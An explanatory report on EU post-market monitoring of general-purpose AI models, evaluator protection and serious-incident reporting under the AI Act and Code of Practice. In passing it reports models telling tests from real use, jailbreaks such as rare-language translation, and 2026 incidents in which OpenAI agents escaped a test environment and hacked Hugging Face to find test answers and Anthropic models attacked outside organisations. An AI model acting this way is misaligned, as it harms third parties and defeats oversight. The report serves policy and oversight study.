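# Post-market monitoring of general-purpose AI models and the protection of independent evaluators

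## Why watch a model after release, and why do outside testers need protection?

Post-market monitoring means watching a product after it has gone on sale to learn whether its risks are still acceptable. For general-purpose AI models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the company that makes the model does some of the monitoring. Academics, security specialists and testing organisations also do some, often without an invitation. To find a weakness, they may have to provoke behaviour that the company's terms of use forbid, so monitoring raises the question of what the company may do to them. In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025; from here on, the Code), a voluntary code for AI companies, deals with both matters in Measure 3.5.

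### Models, versions and systems

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "significant generality", which is open to interpretation. The European Commission (2025) therefore added a rule of thumb in its July guidelines that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model trained with ten times as much computation would not qualify, because it does only one task. The guidelines do not bind the courts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

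The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models, which makes it a model with systemic risk. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. Measure 3.5 is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only the few companies that provide such models.

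People use an AI model through a system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. One company can also build its customer-service chatbot on another company's AI. A single model usually exists in several versions. The provider may tune one for programmers, give another access to extra tools, and keep a third in-house without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests (a helpful-only version).

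These distinctions matter when interpreting a test. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, a filter may have caught the question before it reached the model, the model may have refused, or the chat window may have cut off the answer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) complain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that it is hard to tell which from outside. A business that builds on the bare model gets only one of these protections, the model's own refusal.

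A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. This includes offering the model as a download or through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), a phone app or a website chatbot. The Commission interprets the rule as also covering a company that never offers its model to anyone but uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others.

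A model keeps changing after its first release. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The yardstick is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and in 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach that level. The original provider therefore keeps the duty to monitor its model, even though much of the use may take place in products that other businesses have adapted and run.

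Under the Code, monitoring ends when the provider retires the model from the market. Copies of a downloadable model can keep running after that date, and nobody can recall them.

### What tests before release cannot settle

Providers' tests before release catch many problems. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", where test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Better tests would narrow this gap but not close it, because something usually changes between the test and the time harm occurs.

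How people will use a model often becomes clear only after release. Safety engineering for ordinary products starts from an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on context, wording and connected tools. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users found that they could get it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down within a day. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites Tay as a case of uses that emerge only after release.

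Tools and extra computing power can make a model more capable than it was when the provider tested it. A model that can only write text may describe how to fill in an order form, but once connected to a web browser it can place the order. Extra computing power at the time of use can improve a model's answers. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. An AI system that answers at once proposes a sugar cube, while one that uses more computing power to write out and compare candidates comes to favour coffee beans. The same technique has brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, where stronger answers can also be more dangerous. Signatories to the Code (the providers that sign up to it) are asked to consider other software and computing power at the time of use, but only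 "as reasonably foreseeable".

People can also discover new jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, even if the model hasn't changed since release. Longpre and colleagues list a series of jailbreaks that outsiders found after release. One of the simplest is to translate a forbidden request into a language that was rare in the training data, where the safeguards may work less well.

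Providers also change models after release. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk to fellow researchers, Longpre (2024) said that released models are continually trained further and often given new safeguards. Most of these changes are meant to improve the model, but retraining a chatbot to stop refusing harmless medical questions may also cause it to answer some harmful ones. Earlier test results would then describe a version that customers no longer get.

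Monitoring after release has also become more important recently because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore stay hidden until after release. Observing real use is less affected by this problem, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* warns that someone who uses a model wrongly can make it look unsafe. The people who see the consequences also seldom hold the records.

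### Who does what

The provider, the downstream business, the user and the regulator each have different information about a released model. The provider develops the model, or has another company develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream business builds the model into a product, such as a bank's assistant for its customers. The user types the questions. For general-purpose models in the EU, the regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The provider may see millions of conversations without knowing what anyone did with the answers. The bank hears from the customer who lost money but cannot look inside the model.

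The protection outside testers can expect depends on which of two groups they belong to. In the Code, an independent external evaluator is a person or body that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free from the provider's control in reaching conclusions. Under Measure 3.5, the provider selects a number of these evaluators by published criteria and gives them free access to the model. An unaffiliated researcher, such as a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account who accepted the same terms as every other user, may be just as independent and skilled but has no arrangement with the provider.

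Whistleblowers differ from outside testers because they work, or have worked, for the company and reveal what they learnt there. They usually risk losing a job, and in the EU a different law protects them, the 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules. A student who finds a jailbreak independently does not work for the company, but risks losing their account or, at worst, being sued.

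All these testers look for flaws, which are undesirable behaviours or weaknesses that others can reproduce. For example, a chatbot that invents court cases has a flaw. A flaw is also a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to cause harm or defeat a safeguard, and a jailbreak is one way of exploiting a vulnerability.

This search is often called red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to attack an organisation's systems as an enemy would. AI researchers use the term more broadly, to cover testing for bias and bad advice as well as break-ins. Longpre and colleagues apply it even to outsiders who may not have explicit consent, although permission was once part of the definition and is now in dispute.

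### Research or abuse?

In a hypothetical case, a researcher notices that an oddly worded request makes a chatbot print a stranger's home address and telephone number. One such answer proves little because chatbots make things up, so she writes a script that sends four thousand variants of the request overnight. She checks the results against a public directory and finds that sixty of the people are real.

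The provider's records for that night show one account that sent four thousand automated requests, all trying to get round a safeguard, and received the private details of sixty people. A data thief's records would look the same. Closing the account is a reasonable response to what the provider knows, but it also cuts off the one person who was about to report the leak. If she had expected this, she might have picked a safer topic or kept quiet, and the chatbot would have kept giving out addresses.

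The tester differs from the thief almost entirely in ways the records don't show: whether she keeps or deletes the addresses, whether she tells the provider, and how long she waits before publishing. Schemes to protect testers try to turn these into conditions that someone can check. Measure 3.5 does this for independent external evaluators. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers who follow set rules, can do it for a wider group.

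Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that some of their own colleagues had chosen milder subjects or withheld findings out of caution. The second claim rests on informal conversations among the authors and people they work with, so it shows that the fear exists but gives little indication of how common it is. Several of the same researchers wrote Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. These researchers test models for a living, so they have a stake in the issue, but the restrictive terms they describe were public.

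In the providers' defence, the terms that frighten researchers also deter people who want to misuse the models, as Longpre and colleagues accept. Some companies also ran access programmes for researchers who applied. Longpre and colleagues object that these programmes let a company choose its own evaluators, and that applicants without contacts inside the company might never hear back.

### Older practice in medicine and software

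Monitoring products after release and protecting outside testers both predate AI. A drug trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in fifty thousand, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after they approve a medicine. They do much the same for medical devices. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in medicine, and compares monitoring after release to the continuing reviews of clinicians' practice and the routine quality control of imaging machines. It proposes that developers track drift in the software while hospitals watch for harm in their own work, but acknowledges that data held in separate organisations may make this harder. The comparison with medicines holds for rare harms but is weaker in another respect. A chatbot may change while keeping its name, whereas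 a tablet bought five years after approval has the same contents as the tablets in the trial.

The idea of protecting testers comes from software security, where companies once threatened and sued academics who probed their products. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted the position that "good-faith security research should not be charged". Many software companies now promise not to pursue such researchers, and some pay them; Longpre said Google alone paid more than 12 million dollars a year. This arrangement suits AI poorly for at least two reasons. First, the Justice Department's definition concerns security flaws, and a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm may not have one, so Longpre and colleagues want to extend "good faith" to safety research in general. Second, a software bug often has one obvious owner, but the same jailbreak may work on models from several companies.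 In 2024 a researcher who found one might have had to hunt for the email addresses of individual employees at each company to report it.

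## What must a provider do in the EU once a model is on the market?

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware from theft and intrusion. The duty to monitor follows from the word "use", since a provider can hardly assess risks from use without looking at how people use the model. The article does not contain the phrase "post-market monitoring", but Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, gives monitoring after release as one example of how to keep assessing risk.

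The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code turns Article 55 into ten detailed commitments, each with its own measures. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months. A provider that signs it and keeps to it can cite this as evidence that it complies with the Act.

### High-risk systems fall under Article 72

The Act uses the phrase "post-market monitoring" in Article 72, but that article covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive purposes, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. The provider must follow a written plan for collecting data on the system's performance, and must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring tool on an OpenAI model, the firm has duties under Article 72 and OpenAI has duties under Article 55.

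The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), written during the negotiations, the proposal moved them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether technical standards were ready. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one high-risk duty, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so providers have little to do under it until the high-risk rules take effect.

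The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more to supervise. According to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model. ChatGPT is one such system.

### What the provider must look for

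Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a released model mainly to learn whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the provider defines tiers of model capability and explains why the risk is acceptable at the tier its model has reached. For cyberattacks, a model in a low tier might help a beginner write simple malware, while one in a high tier might break into a defended company network unaided. Monitoring can show that a model belongs in a higher tier than the provider thought.

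Monitoring also shows whether the provider needs to update its Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office, by the time of release, why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. For example, a provider might write that its reasoning depends on nobody finding a reliable way past its biology filter. Part of monitoring is then to check whether anyone has found one.

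Finally, monitoring helps the provider forecast when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its models has reached. Signatories promise only their "best efforts" in making these forecasts.

For these purposes the provider gathers information about the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as the tools it can use) and its effects. A provider that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model inside those products. The Code has no equivalent requirement for products that other businesses run on the model. Its preamble recognises that cooperation with those businesses is important and may involve agreements to share information, but it does not require the provider to obtain their records.

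The Code lists eleven examples of monitoring methods:

- collecting feedback from users
- offering channels, possibly anonymous, for reporting problems
- providing forms for reporting incidents
- running bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws
- setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards
- talking frequently with people whom the model affects
- searching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model
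- supporting research on the model by academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers
- logging and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy
- collecting information about breaches of the terms of use and the incidents that follow
- monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as a hidden chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers)

Signatories promise only to "take into account" these methods, so a provider that considers a bug bounty and decides against it has kept that promise. But its monitoring as a whole must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A provider that relied on user feedback alone would struggle to meet that standard, because someone using the model to design a pathogen has no reason to report the misuse. Signatories must also keep track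 of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so the Office can find out why a provider left a method out.

The same measure also forbids retaliation against the independent external evaluators who test the model under it.

### From a finding to a decision

Monitoring is one part of the continuous assessment that Measure 1.2 requires. The provider also runs quick tests, often automated, at trigger points chosen in advance, such as after a set period or when a new group of users gets access. If the tests, the monitoring or a serious incident raises concern, the provider investigates more widely or in more depth. It may have to repeat the full assessment it carried out before release, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier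 assessment that still holds.

A provider must carry out a full reassessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Measure 7.6 gives examples: a warning condition set by the provider has been met, the model or its use has changed, or researchers have shown that the original tests were unreliable. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved only a similar model from another company.

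The deadlines depend on what has happened:

| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The provider plans a change that would materially undermine its case for the model's safety | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | Before the change reaches the market |
| The provider discovers another reason why that case may no longer hold | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" |
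| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| The provider has reason to doubt its risk framework, or a year has passed | Review the framework | Every 12 months at the latest |
| The provider has approved an updated Model Report | Give the AI Office access to it | Within five business days |

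The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same, if a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. The first exception applies even if the people using the model, or their reasons for using it, change. If a million teenagers started using an unchanged chatbot as a therapist, the provider could skip its six-monthly update. Only the general duty to respond to a material change in use would remain, and it has no fixed deadline.

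The framework in the table is the company-wide document that describes how a signatory manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.3, the signatory reviews whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It also records any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. If those failures could recur, it must make a plan to correct them.

If a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act before proceeding. The provider can tighten the licence or usage restrictions, or withdraw or recall the model, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and carry out another round of assessment. The provider decides which of these steps are needed, but the AI Office can now disagree and impose its own measures.

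### An example: giving a released model a new tool

Suppose a provider sells a model that writes code and now wants to let it run that code on a machine with internet access. Even without retraining, the model could then try an attack, read the error message and try again.

Under Measure 7.6, additional tools can be a reason for an update if the change is material. A computer with an internet connection would almost certainly qualify, but a calculator probably would not. The provider initially judges whether a change is material.

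Before any customer gets the tool, the provider must complete a full assessment. It identifies what the tool makes possible, such as breaking into other companies' networks or copying the model to an outside server, and then tests the model with the tool attached, because the Code requires tests to match the expected conditions of use. The testers must also try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a relevant attacker would. For most risks and methods, the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum. Independent external evaluators also take part, unless the model is exempt or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

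Some earlier results may still hold. For instance, a tool for running code may make little difference to how well the model persuades voters, so the provider might not need to repeat the persuasion tests. If the remaining results show an unacceptable risk, the provider could limit which websites the model can contact, and then assess it again. Once the risks are acceptable, the provider updates the Model Report, adds a log of the changes and obtains the approvals its own rules require.

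The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. It must finish the updated report before the launch, but then has five business days to submit it. It can delay submission by up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report immediately. Customers could therefore be using the tool before the Office has read about it.

When a customer adds the tool, any reassessment comes afterwards. A business that uses the model through an API can connect the model to its own machines without asking anyone, and the provider may never find out. If it does, it only has to reassess within a reasonable time of finding out, because it made no deliberate change itself.

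A model's use of tools can also bring it under Article 55. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Providers often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one. Under the Code, they need not repeat some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. This applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Finally, the provider must know of no other difference that would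 make the new model materially more dangerous.

An exempt model needs no external evaluation before release, and outside evaluators have no right to free access to it afterwards. If the exemption covers every systemic risk, the six-monthly updates are no longer required either. The provider must still monitor the model and report serious incidents.

As written, the exemption is narrow. Each new flagship model usually scores well above the last, so the models that most worry regulators should rarely qualify. The provider must explain its reasoning in the Model Report, where the AI Office can check it, and must allow a safety margin for errors in the comparison. Comparison with a competitor's model is also difficult, because the provider needs enough information about that model, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces), to assess it fully.

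Two features widen the exemption in practice. First, a model that was already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, so long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This matters less each year as those models fall behind. The more lasting problem is that the benchmark comparison measures only ability, although small, cheap models may have far more users than the flagship and, according to the Code, some risks grow with a model's reach.

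The exemption also makes mistakes harder to detect. One of its conditions is that no known differences make the new model more dangerous, but it removes the free access that outside evaluators might use to find such differences. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference or meet the requirements in full. It is therefore important to monitor a reference model closely even if few people still use it, because the case for other models may depend on it.

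### Are the requirements too vague?

Much of the Code depends on how adjectives are interpreted. Monitoring must be "appropriate", signatories must admit an "adequate" number of evaluators, and many duties arise only after a "material" change. The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", so one company could admit two evaluators and another twenty, and both could call the number adequate. An evaluator whom a company turns away has no required minimum to cite in a complaint.

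The provider is also the first to decide how these words apply to its own conduct. In November 2026 three campaign and research groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a related concern in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them.

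The case for flexibility is that fixed rules go out of date quickly in this field. In their statement accompanying the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting give the Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations as an example. They write that it may have been appropriate when it captured a handful of models, but that hundreds could exceed it within a few years. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. A compulsory list of monitoring techniques could become outdated just as fast, and might burden a small provider with methods designed for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

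The Code's preamble states that "appropriate" measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which, according to the glossary, goes beyond the best practice that providers already accept.

This defence is stronger for methods than for numbers and deadlines. The Code sets precise limits elsewhere, such as five business days for handing over a report. A minimum number of evaluators, or a final deadline for reassessing a model after a worrying discovery, would not have tied providers to any particular technique. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, and asked the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime, so the missing figures could be added in a review or in the guidance.

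### Who has signed, and what binds the others

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 are small or specialised companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so that chapter makes little difference to them for now. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

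The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that breaks a commitment in it has not automatically broken the law, but it loses its simplest way of showing legal compliance. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Article 55 applies to every provider that has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. A provider that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies. According to Christoph, under the Commission's guidelines signatories will receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information, in greater detail. A provider that has not signed has made none of the specific commitments in Measure 3.5, and Article 55 does not mention free access for evaluators or protection from retaliation. Someone who tests the models of Meta, which has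 not signed, therefore cannot rely on either.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its advisory panel of 60 independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the technical means of access, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

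The AI Office can also require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers during it legally binding. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than 9 billion euros.

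The Office has few people for this work. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, then reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 work on safety, the total would be about 78. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone, and for faster recruitment and higher pay to compete with AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Without enough specialists, the Office may be able to collect Model Reports but not to test many of the claims in them.

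### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

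Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from third parties, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It also asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that too.

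The Commission has since turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

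Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Any case will face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A decision would clarify how far the Act applies to a company's internal research, but the answers to the August requests are likely to be more useful for establishing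 what counts as appropriate monitoring of a released model.

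## What must be reported when something goes wrong, and how fast?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". In some cases the provider must also tell national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the Code does for its signatories. The first hard test of these rules was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

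### When is an incident serious?

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
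- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition includes indirect harm. If a patient died because a nurse followed a dose misstated by a hospital's AI assistant, the death would qualify. Near misses are excluded, however serious, so a model's failed attempt to shut down a power station would not qualify.

Many cases are less clear. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have complained. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk systems, which have their own reporting duty in Article 73, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. The provider of a general-purpose model can reason by analogy, but must decide for itself whether, for example, the theft of private software code is "serious harm to property".

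### Deadlines and contents under the Code

Commitment 9 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters, even by the model itself | 5 days |
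| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A signatory has ten days to report a death but only two to report a failed power grid, probably because a grid failure or an intruder in a network can keep doing damage that the authorities may still be able to stop.

The reporting period starts when the signatory learns or reasonably suspects that its model played a part in the incident. If a power company needs three weeks to trace a blackout to an AI model, the signatory's two days begin only when it hears of the connection. This is fair to a signatory that could not have known earlier, but it also gives signatories with poor monitoring more time than those with good monitoring.

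Measure 9.1 limits that advantage. Signatories must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, customers and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities.

The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's involvement. The company also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. If it does not yet know something, it can say so in the report and still file on time.

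While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. As information becomes available, it adds related patterns from its monitoring and a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company makes the initial judgement about whether this has happened, so a slow response delays the final report, though the four-weekly updates continue. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

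The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal writes that it would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

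The five-day category is legally difficult because the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary says the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A company could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also seriously harmed property, infrastructure or rights. The counterargument is that signatories explicitly accepted a deadline for cybersecurity breaches and agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

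### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own. They use information about near misses to identify systemic risks, and they may have to review their risk framework or update a Model Report after a near miss. If a serious incident follows, the report on it must include any connected pattern of near misses.

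Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act does not mention near misses. Signatories therefore have a high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for tracking. The AI Office can ask to see their key decisions on risk, but it must first know there is something to ask about. Otherwise it may not learn of a near miss until it receives an updated Model Report, which can arrive months later, or the report on the accident that the near miss foreshadowed.

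### Reporting duties in the United States and China

In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

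Under California's law, which has applied since January 2026, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

The state laws require far less detail than the Code. According to Arnold and Llerena, a report under these laws needs little more than the date and a brief summary. After the Hugging Face break-in, they wanted to know how hard it was for the models to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A full report under the Code would answer much of this because it includes the root cause, the chain of events and related near misses, but it need not include how quickly the company warned the victim.

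China also requires reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) listed China and the EU as the only jurisdictions requiring them for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, before California passed its law.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, and the other was an internal research prototype. Agents built on them (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report and Arnold and Llerena give these dates:

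- **11–13 July:** the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concluded that this activity was probably connected with the attack, and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement to the public.

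OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but neither OpenAI nor the Office has published the date. The only indication is in an unsigned online article. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, though an informal warning is not necessarily a report under the Code. If the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach is counted from 20 July, it would have expired on 25 July, and a report filed that day would have needed an update by 22 August.

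#### Did OpenAI owe the EU a report?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The case for a duty to report is much stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved, had already been released. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, but the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model. OpenAI says that the prototype did most of the work, but this does little to help its case, because the duty covers indirect involvement.

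The harm was also substantial. According to OpenAI, its agents gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. That is a cyberattack under the Code. It is less clearly serious harm to property under the Act, because nobody has published an estimate of the damage. But after an intruder has controlled its live systems, a company must at least investigate and replace its credentials.

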